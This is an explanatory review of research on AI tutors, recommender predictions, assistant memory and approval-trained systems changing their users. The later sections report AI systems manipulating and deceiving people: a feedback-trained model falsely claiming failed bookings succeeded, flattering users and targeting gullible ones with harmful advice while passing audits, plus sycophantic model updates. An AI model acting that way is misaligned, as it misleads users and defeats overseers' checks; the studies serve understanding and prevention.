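Students who had never been helped by a teacher received help in 2.6 percent of class sessions, compared with 6.8 percent for students who had been helped before. Much of that gap could be because the second group needed more help. The researchers adjusted for how long students sat idle, how late they started, the size of the session and lasting differences between students and classes. Students who had been helped before still had 32 percent higher odds of being helped again, which at such low rates is roughly the difference between a 3 percent and a 4 percent chance. The researchers did not adjust for students' mistakes, so teachers may have returned to some students because they kept struggling.

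In interviews, nine teachers said they tried to spread their attention fairly. One thought that a student who had already been helped twice should probably get one-on-one support later, rather than more time in class. The records suggest that spreading attention fairly is hard. A student who sat idle in one session was slightly less likely to get help in the next, even though teachers ranked idleness among the most urgent signals. Students who had just learned new skills were also less likely to get help, which seems a sensible use of the teacher's time.

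Students tended to learn more in sessions where they got help, but the help did not predict how many new skills they learned in the next session. Teachers recorded a visit in only 364 of 9,565 student sessions, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit. In NC State's *Teachers Tend to Help the Same Kids Repeatedly*, Jin suggests that dashboards could show teachers how they divide their time. A student the teacher has not visited for weeks would then be as visible as one who gets every answer wrong.

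### What students learned in the trials

Unequal treatment matters most if it changes what students learn. Several 2026 trials measured learning, but they compared students with and without an AI tutor, rather than students whom the tutor treated differently.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes Google's trial in Sierra Leone, which included 1,763 students in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade mathematics classes. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The feature is designed to ask questions instead of giving answers. Teachers planned the Gemini lessons and led the class discussions, and students worked with Gemini in pairs. An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

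Classes that used Gemini finished 0.26 SD ahead, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This implies that students in those countries usually gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a year, which is why a gain of 0.26 SD in eight weeks equals more than a year of progress.

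Stronger students gained the most. The programme's effect rose by 0.195 SD for each additional SD in a student's starting score. By that estimate, a student with an average starting score gained 0.25 SD, one who started 1 SD higher gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started 1 SD lower gained about 0.06 SD. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) acknowledges this as a challenge and says that tools should help most where students need it most.

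Results also differed by grade level. Eighth-graders gained about 0.35 SD, while seventh-graders with Gemini ended 0.08 SD behind those without it. The two patterns may overlap, because both grades took the same test and the older students had studied mathematics for a year longer. Google suspects that weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers hold some students back, but in its data the effect did not depend on reading scores.

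In Tennessee, the AI tutor made much less difference. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covered two years of daily remedial mathematics sessions for students below grade level in 18 middle schools. Within each school, the study randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The other grades continued as usual, often with practice software that had no AI tutor.

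The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without AI. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but half wrote to it in 17 percent or less of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Many of their messages were bare answers to its questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and only about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Among students who had the programme, those who mastered more skills made larger gains. After the researchers adjusted for skills mastered, students who chatted more did not make larger gains. Students who master more skills may also be more motivated, so this comparison is only suggestive.

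The platform set each student's starting level from the district's regular mathematics test, which students sat up to three times a year, and teachers could change the placement. Placement therefore did not depend only on a student's answers to exercises the platform had chosen, and a student it underrated could get a new placement within months. Oreopoulos and Low measured the results with the same test, so some of the gain may come from practising the material it covers. They plan to add results from the state exam, which has no connection to the platform.

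The University of Maryland asked Jing Liu, an education researcher there, to test its AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their classes in autumn 2025, and that it reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades. The trial included only 30 instructors, though, and final grades can reflect how an instructor marks as well as what students have learned.

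Other trials with adults had better results. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, report gains from AI that instructors designed. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Across the trials, the evidence on whether AI tutors help is mixed. The teachers in Sierra Leone built lessons around the tool, while students in Tennessee could ignore it, and that difference may matter as much as the quality of the model.

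### Dependence and entrenchment

An AI tutor can leave a student with less skill in two ways. It may do work she would have learned from, so that she comes to depend on it, or it may underestimate her and offer her less, which entrenches the low estimate. Most of the experimental evidence of harm concerns dependence.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics either with GPT-4 or without AI. Compared with students who practised without AI, those who could ask GPT-4 anything did 48 percent better on the practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. They did even better in practice and about as well on the exam as the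 students who had practised without AI. Oreopoulos and Low cite the experiment as support for Khanmigo's design, which also withholds answers.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior developers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without one, and they did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Within the AI group, developers who asked for explanations or used the assistant to check their understanding did better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who did better may already have been keener to learn.

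Students who practice less do not always score measurably lower. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such trials, describes one in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto for a little over half an hour. Students with ChatGPT tried fewer practice questions, but their scores on an exam without AI did not differ significantly from those of the other students. They scored 0.04 SD higher if they could use ChatGPT freely and 0.12 SD lower if they also got advice on how to learn with it. Half an hour may be too short for a difference in practice to show up in exam scores.

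Better answers during practice are also a poor guide to learning. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help after a mistake made students more likely to get the next attempt right. On a delayed test, the most promising result was a marginally significant gain for students who had AI help and also had to keep practising until they mastered the material. Requiring mastery without AI did not improve delayed scores. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 empirical studies of language models in education, lists over-reliance and weaker independent learning skills among the risks.

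Dependence and entrenchment bias a tutor's estimate of a student's ability in opposite directions. If the tutor counts answers that a student got with a lot of help, it will overestimate her and may move her on too soon. A dependent student does much worse when the help is gone, and she needs less help with the same work. In the drift model, the tutor underestimates the student and makes the exercises too easy. An underrated student may do better than expected when she gets a hard problem, and she needs harder work, perhaps with more help.

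The two problems can also reinforce each other. Suppose a tutor underrates Dana, so it explains every step before she has tried it. She gets little practice solving problems herself, her unaided work suffers, and the next test seems to confirm the low estimate. This is plausible, but the experiments above don't test it. Bastani and colleagues, for instance, randomly assigned students to different tools, so the harm they found did not begin with a low estimate of particular students.

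### What results by earlier achievement can show

None of these audits and trials links different treatment by an AI tutor to different learning. Tan and colleagues measured comments, and Zhao and colleagues measured conversations with a simulated student. Jin and colleagues followed real students' learning, but the unequal treatment came from teachers. The trials measured what real students learned, but did not vary how a tutor treated students with the same ability.

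Results by earlier achievement don't show whether the tutor gives stronger students better lessons. In Sierra Leone, comparisons with similar students in classes without Gemini suggest that the programme probably widened the gap between strong and weak students, but they don't show why. Stronger students may have asked better questions, or the lessons may have assumed knowledge that weaker students lacked. When two students shared a tablet, the stronger one may also have done most of the thinking, even though they were supposed to swap roles between lessons.

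Google recorded more than 113,000 messages from the trial. Guiding questions appeared in 76 percent of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in 2 percent. Students shared devices, so the researchers could not match conversations to individual test scores. As a result, they cannot tell whether weaker students got easier questions from Gemini, or whether students who got easier questions learned less. They plan to link specific tutoring moves to learning in future trials.

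A trial that finds no difference by earlier achievement is also hard to interpret. In Tennessee, the programme's effect did not clearly depend on students' earlier scores, but the estimates could rule out only large differences. Nearly all the students also started below grade level, so the trial could not compare them with strong students. In *StudentBench*, each of the 13 AI tutors had only 12 to 35 students for each combination of mathematical topic and starting level. With groups that small, a tutor can easily look good for weak students and bad for strong ones by chance.

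Even a very large trial could miss entrenchment if it grouped students only by their earlier scores. The students at risk are those the tutor underrates, and they can be at any level of the class. A strong student whom the tutor rates as mediocre may lose more than a weak student whose low estimate is correct. If a few students like Dana fall behind while most of their classmates gain, the average can still rise in every score group.

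## Do predictions about what people want change what they want?

At Oak School, Rosenthal and Jacobson gave teachers random predictions about their pupils. Since at least 2003, researchers have tested the same idea on tastes by giving people false predictions about what they will like or choose and seeing whether the predictions come true. These studies have used films, jokes, potential dates and small sums of money.

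Such a prediction can seem to come true for different reasons. Suppose a streaming service predicts that a viewer will love a film she would otherwise find mediocre. The prediction may change only her rating, so that she gives the film four stars instead of three without enjoying it any more. It may change her choice, so that she watches the film instead of another because she trusts the service. Only if she comes to like that kind of film, and still picks similar ones months later when no service is advising her, has her preference changed in a lasting way. In the service's data, all three cases look like a correct prediction.

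### Altered stars

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to rate films they had already rated. Without a prediction, people gave much the same ratings as before. When they saw a "predicted" rating one point above or below their original one, their new ratings moved in that direction. The study also found that users can detect a system that manipulates its predictions. According to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*, the researchers knew of no earlier work on how recommendations affect users' opinions.

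The participants had to remember how much they had liked each film, and people who remember only vaguely may rely on whatever number they see. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues therefore had people rate things they had just seen. Their three experiments later appeared in a journal as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013).

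In the first study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Beforehand, the researchers falsely told some of them that a recommender system expected them to give it 1.5 stars out of 5, and others that it expected 4.5. Those told 1.5 gave the episode 2.78 stars on average, those told 4.5 gave it 3.48, and those who saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

Other participants saw the invented number only after the episode, just before they rated it. The gap was nearly as large (2.88 and 3.43 stars), and the timing had no significant effect. A number shown afterward can't have changed how much people enjoyed the episode while watching, so it probably changed their ratings instead. Psychologists call this anchoring. People who are unsure of an answer start from a number they have just seen and don't move far enough away from it. But they don't follow just any number. When the researchers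 described the system as an early test version, the gap shrank to 2.83 and 3.08 stars, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The second experiment used a real recommender system. Each of 197 people watched a show new to them after seeing the system's true prediction, a prediction 1.5 stars too high or too low, or no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 stars above the true prediction when the displayed prediction was too high, and 0.12 stars below it when the displayed prediction was too low. People who saw the true prediction and people who saw none gave almost the same ratings, averaging 0.13 and 0.14 stars above the true prediction, respectively.

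In the third, 61 people rated jokes next to predictions that were off by up to 1.5 stars in either direction. On average, their ratings moved by 0.35 stars for each star of error. If a recommender's honest mistakes have the same pull, they will look smaller than they are. Let $t$ be the rating a person would give without seeing a prediction, $s$ the prediction on the screen and $r$ the rating she actually gives. Then

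$$r = t + 0.35\,(s - t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s - r = 0.65\,(s - t)$$

A prediction that is a full star too high seems only 0.65 stars too high. Developers often average the squares of such errors, and by that measure the system's error would look less than half its true size, even if no one's taste had changed.

### A false match

OkCupid, a dating site, tested whether a false prediction also changes what people do. The site asks users about their views and habits and the answers they want from a partner, then calculates a match percentage for each pair. Rudder (2014), one of the site's founders, explains in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* that this percentage correlated with successful messages, longer conversations and exchanges of contact details. But users could see the percentage, and Rudder wondered whether it worked only because the site told people that it did.

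OkCupid told some pairs with a true match of 30 percent that their match was 90 percent. Malysz (2016), in *OKCupid*, reports that when users saw the true number, the chance that one would write to the other was 14.2 percent, and about 10 percent of first messages led to a conversation of at least four messages. When they saw 90 percent, the figures were 16.9 and 17 percent. Multiplying the two rates in each case implies that the chance of a conversation doubled, from about 1.4 to 2.9 percent.

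The site then showed random percentages to pairs with true matches of 30, 60 and 90 percent. Wade (2014) notes in *Does Homogamy Matter* that two-thirds of the displayed numbers were therefore wrong. Pairs did best when the number was both high and true. According to Rudder, pairs who were not good matches but saw a high number did about as well as good matches who did not see one. So the percentage did predict something, but part of its apparent success came from people believing it. Rudder did not publish enough detail to calculate a margin of error.

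This experiment measured choices, which can change even when preferences don't. One reader commented under Rudder's post that she had spent hours with matches above 90 percent who bored her, hoping that things would improve. The percentage had changed what she expected of these people, but perhaps not what she wanted in a partner. Exchanging four messages also takes much less interest than going on a first date. OkCupid told users the correct percentages after the experiment, but Rudder reports only their messages and exchanges of contact details, so we don't know whether the mismatched pairs still liked each other after learning the truth.

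### Giving up a sure dollar

A prediction can affect a choice even if it contains no information about how good the options are. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this on 1,305 people, mostly with a game based on Newcomb's paradox.

The player sees two boxes and may take both or only Box B. Box A contains $1. Before she chooses, an AI system has supposedly predicted what she will do. Box B contains $3 if the system predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She doesn't know the prediction, and nothing she does now can change what is in Box B.

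| Her choice | AI predicted only Box B | AI predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays a dollar more. But a player who thinks that the AI can foresee her decision may reason that if she takes only Box B, the AI will have known that she would, and the $3 will be there. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning, because she treats her own choice as evidence of what the box contains. If she thinks the AI is right with probability $p$, she expects

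$$\text{only Box B: } 3p \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } 1 + 3(1-p)$$

and Box B alone looks better once $p$ is above two-thirds.

In the first experiment, 41 percent of players gave up the sure dollar when an AI had supposedly made the prediction, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel decided what was in Box B. In the second, the shares were 42 to 45 percent with the AI and 15.3 percent with a random generator. Some players first had a chat with a bot that profiled them and ended by announcing that it knew what they would do, but this didn't add to the effect. Across both experiments, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this would raise a chance of 15.3 percent to 38 percent.)

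Predictions made by humans also have this effect. Naito and Shirado also gave 303 people imaginary situations with the same structure. In one, a company has already used a prediction of whether an applicant will go to interviews elsewhere to decide whether to hire her. She then has to decide whether to turn down another interview. People gave up the extra benefit in 10.6 percent of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7 percent when an AI had made one, and 36.6 percent when a human expert had.

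Players rarely said they simply liked one option better. Naito and Shirado conclude that the prediction changed how people reasoned rather than what they preferred, which seems right, since the players presumably all wanted more money. It is less clear that they used evidential reasoning. On average, players in the second experiment thought the AI would be right about 62 or 63 percent of the time, below the two-thirds needed for this reasoning to favor taking only Box B. Players who took only Box B also thought the AI was about as accurate as players who took both boxes did.

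Some players said they were trying to outwit the AI. They expected it to predict that they would play safe and take both boxes, so they took only Box B. This is the worst possible plan under the rules, because that prediction leaves Box B empty and the players with nothing. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call a feedback loop self-negating when people react to a prediction in a way that prevents the predicted outcome. Players seem to have lost at least some of the money by trying to prove the prediction wrong, rather than by deferring to the AI.

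In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other half, that they would take both boxes. Although these predictions never changed, their overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent. The rise came from the group predicted to take both boxes, in which only 30.6 percent still took Box B alone by the fifth round.

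Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but ordinary learning could explain much of it. Players in that group who took only Box B found it empty every time, so they had good reason to take both in the next round. In the other group, players who took only Box B got their $3 each time and had little reason to change. The prediction did help make itself true, but it may have done so just by emptying Box B, which made taking it alone worthless. No group played five rounds with a random generator, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning from the influence of the prediction itself.

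### Assistants that remember

An assistant can similarly make some choices less available when it stops offering what it predicts the user won't want. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all keep information about a user between conversations. In ChatGPT, the model saves short notes with an internal tool. When the software adds these notes to a new question, they influence the answer much as if the user had typed them. For the man with the news summaries, one note could be that he prefers three lines.

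In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 such notes in chat histories donated by 80 ChatGPT users. About half contained psychological information, such as a user's goals, beliefs or emotions. One example is a note that the user fears failure, particularly when making major career decisions. An assistant with that note might suggest safer jobs to her, giving her fewer chances to find out that she had become braver.

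In 84 percent of cases, what the user had said directly supported the note. But a note can accurately record a conversation and still describe the person poorly. The note about three-line summaries would count as supported, because the man once asked for them.

Notes about a user can also remain after they stop being true. In a pilot test for *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), language models updated a user profile over eight rounds of conversation, with instructions to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The researchers chose this rule because memory systems in real products also tend to keep existing entries. Under such a rule, the note about the man's news would stay until he said outright that he wanted longer articles.

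A model can also fill the gaps in a profile with stereotypes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research in which models received descriptions of people with unusual combinations of traits and views. The models sometimes expressed stereotypical views instead of the ones in the description. A user whose opinions are unusual for her age or job may therefore get answers meant for a more typical person.

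### More agreement

Personal information can also make an assistant more likely to side with the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic, or excessively agreeable, if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no background, with a student's past conversations, or with a profile drawn from those conversations.

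| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with past conversations (points) | Change with a profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Oddly, a short profile had a much larger effect on three of the models than the conversations it summarised. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information in it. If so, developers could reduce the problem by changing the instruction, without deleting the information. All five models are more than a year old by late 2026, and the newest, GPT 5.1, showed no significant change.

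The researchers also had two of the models explain political topics, and asked the students how closely each explanation matched their own views. Past conversations made the explanations match more closely only when the model could infer a student's politics correctly. In those cases the match rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. The experiment didn't test whether the students' own views changed.

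There is less evidence that memory narrows what people see. Dash and colleagues warn of a "conversational filter bubble", but their study of stored notes doesn't test for one. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment in which people searched more selectively when they used language models to learn about political topics, but it concerns language models in general, not memory. Researchers could test whether memory changes preferences by adding false notes to randomly chosen users' profiles, removing the notes after a few months, and seeing what those users then choose for themselves, but none of these studies did so.

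### Correcting the profile

Memory also has benefits. Someone who has told an assistant that she is vegetarian, or that she codes in Python, doesn't have to repeat it in every conversation. Without a profile, the assistant has to guess what she wants from what most people want, which works worst for people with unusual needs. An accurate prediction also doesn't have to distort people's preferences. In the experiment with the real recommender system, people who saw its actual predictions rated the shows much like people who saw none.

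Users can also overrule an assistant more easily than a pupil can overrule a teacher. The man can ask for the full article today and tell the assistant to stop shortening his news. OpenAI's help page tells ChatGPT users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers", and they can review, change and delete the notes it has saved.

In practice, the system saves most notes without being asked. Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly asked for only 4 percent of the notes. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 4.6 percent, among 7,051 memory updates. Dash and colleagues searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they probably missed requests like "always answer in French". Even if the true share were several times higher, most notes would still come from remarks that users made for some other purpose, and users can delete those notes only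 if they know about them.

An assistant may assume things about a user that aren't in its saved notes. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks ChatGPT to help her write a short email asking for sick leave. She says nothing about her job, her health or how she gets on with her manager, but a model can make plausible guesses about all three. Even if she deletes a saved note, the model may draw the conclusion it contained again from her next request.

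The researchers built an interface that shows people what a model has inferred about them and which of their messages led to each inference. With such an interface, the man could see that the model had inferred that he liked short news from a single request on a busy day.

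## Do systems trained on approval learn to change their users?

Dana's tutor held her back by mistake and gained nothing from it. A system trained on people's approval, by contrast, can get higher scores by making its users easier to please.

### How approval can reward influence

Suppose an assistant earns a point whenever a user approves of one of its suggestions, and training strengthens whatever behaviour leads to more points. The assistant's suggestions can gradually change how readily a person approves. If the assistant happens to make someone easier to please, that person later approves more often, and training strengthens the earlier behaviour. The assistant can therefore learn to manipulate users without anyone programming it to.

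For example, the man who gets his news in three lines might approve of 60 percent of stories while his interests are broad, but of 90 percent if he cared only about his football club. Suppose that narrowing his interests takes 20 stories, and that he likes only 40 percent of those. Over $T$ stories, the assistant can expect

$$\text{leaving him alone: } 0.6\,T \qquad\qquad \text{narrowing his interests: } 0.4 \times 20 + 0.9\,(T-20)$$

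approvals. Over 100 stories, narrowing his interests earns 80 approvals instead of 60. Over 20 stories it earns only 8 instead of 12, so an assistant trained to maximise approval over such a short period would have no reason to do it.

Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may score higher by soothing her worries about her health than by holding her to her diet. She goes back to fast food and is truly satisfied, so her later ratings don't show that anything went wrong.

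The computer scientist Stuart Russell has applied this argument to social media. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he argues that feeds built to maximise clicks first show people what they like, then change them, through hundreds of small nudges a day, into people who click more. He thinks this is a by-product of the design and that nobody intended it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the more general problem, in which a capable machine pursues a fixed objective that people specified incompletely.

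It is harder to show that social media feeds already work this way. Russell believes that people with extreme political views click more predictably, which would reward a feed for making its users more extreme. But extreme videos may attract more clicks immediately, even from people whose views never change. A feed trained only on immediate clicks would then recommend the same videos, whether or not changing users' views led to more clicks later.

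### Simulated readers and viewers

Researchers can separate these explanations in a simulation because they control what a program gains from changing its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts with a simple game in which a program either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in that round but raises it by a full point in the next, much as a recommender might give up a click today to make its users more predictable tomorrow. A program trained only on the current round's score should always defect, and with an ordinary training algorithm it almost always did.

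The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each copy was still trained without regard to the future, but copies that had cooperated earlier could have higher scores when the outer loop compared them.

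Another algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs without any outer loop. It tended to repeat its last action, so it was often cooperating again when it collected the point for cooperating in the previous round. This made cooperation look better than it was.

Krueger and his co-authors also simulated a news site. A program predicted which kind of article each reader would click on and put that kind at the top of the page. Seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. Over 20 runs, adding the outer loop made the predictions accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Among programs that were right more than 60 percent of the time, those with the outer loop had changed their readers more than equally accurate programs without it.

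The researchers wrote the rules by which readers changed, so the simulation is not evidence about real readers. But it shows that a developer can make a system more likely to change its users by changing the training method while keeping its target the same. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the programs between separate groups of users, so that no program benefited from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

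*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders trained for immediate engagement with ones trained for long-run engagement. It represented each viewer's taste as a direction on a circle. Viewers gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected the recommender to offer. Their tastes started near 130 degrees, but a recommender could get more engagement from viewers with tastes near 270 degrees, where their choices were most predictable.

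A third recommender was also trained for long-run engagement, but it received extra reward for choices that viewers would have valued with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations.

| Trained for | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes formed under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
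| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement plus the extra reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-run engagement moved most viewers' tastes into one small range. What they now chose had no value by their original tastes. The recommender trained for immediate engagement pushed viewers in the same direction, but less strongly. The extra reward largely prevented the shift but led to 30 percent less engagement, so a company that compared the three recommenders by engagement alone would choose the one that changed its viewers most. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they point out that not every real service does.

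### Language models that learn whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the argument on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one scenario, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to steal or take drugs, and the model learned to encourage the users who liked it.

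In the scenario that came closest to changing a person, users hadn't yet decided whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. The researchers admit this set-up is unrealistic.

They then made the therapy scenario less extreme by having only 2 percent of users reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their worst ideas, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main experiment, the users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible, but the model also learned to target them using other cues.

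This behaviour is easy to miss. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13 percent chance of seeing none that involved a user from the 2 percent. The model also scored no worse on standard tests of flattery and toxic language than it had before the training.

Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding safety examples made little difference in the therapy scenario, even when they made up to three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from making them instead. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

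These were small models from 2024, and their simulated users rewarded bad behaviour much more consistently than people seem to. Meta's *From Preference Data to Personalization*, from October 2026, examined human ratings of paired answers in three datasets that developers use for training. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The difference was often largest where the user was right.

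There are important exceptions, though. When users made mistaken moral claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where ordinary users vote on answers. It trailed by 2.3 points in a dataset from five countries that was designed to cover diverse values. So how much human ratings reward flattery depends on who gives them and what they are rating.

Language models also rate answers during training, and the instructions they follow can reward flattery by accident. The Meta team asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set of rules rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 such values, the researchers trained a small model with rules that favoured the value, and again with rules that favoured its opposite. On average, unwarranted agreement appeared in 39.9 percent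 of test answers after the first kind of training and 36.9 percent after the second. The gap is small, even though the team had picked these values because they seemed likely to produce it. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

The team also tested 14 commercial and open models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models had no information about the user beyond the question, their rates of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.2 to 48 percent, so developers can evidently keep the rate very low. The rate also depended on the user, at 34.2 percent when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 percent when the user seemed open to it. This difference looks like a mild form of the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, but the test does not show whether training on approval caused it.

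### What flattery does to people's judgement

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

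This shows that approval can reward flattery outside a simulation, but it doesn't show that flattery changes people. The best evidence that it does comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues. In their experiments on personal conflicts, people who got flattering answers were about 1.1 points more convinced on the rating scale that they were right, and about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again.

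So the people whose judgement had shifted gave the AI more approval, which developers might use for training. But the experiments measured what people thought and intended, and a stronger sense of being right in one quarrel may not last or carry over to the next.

### Distorted judgement in real conversations

Anthropic has searched for such effects in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, another model read the conversations and rated three risks: that the conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user could hand moral judgements over to Claude, and that the user could let Claude make personal decisions and write personal messages.

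A severe risk of distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe risks, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this risk. Severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

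The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories Claude had confirmed. In 0.018 percent, they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. The researchers found no such signs for moral judgements, but users may not notice such a change or mention it to Claude.

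To find out whether users approved of these conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with at least a moderate risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but not those in which they had acted against their values. A plausible explanation is that someone who regrets sending a message can complain, while someone who now believes in a conspiracy has no reason to. Ratings may therefore be least reliable where an assistant has influenced someone most successfully.

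We can't tell from these figures how much Claude changed anyone. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation and didn't know what the person had believed before or did afterwards. Many users asked Claude to confirm suspicions they already had. The people who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate.

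Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's own reward models favoured risky answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke such answers, generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to pick one. The chosen responses were about as risky as the average response. Unlike raw user ratings, the reward model did not clearly favour risky answers, but it did little to discourage them.

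### How far the objections hold

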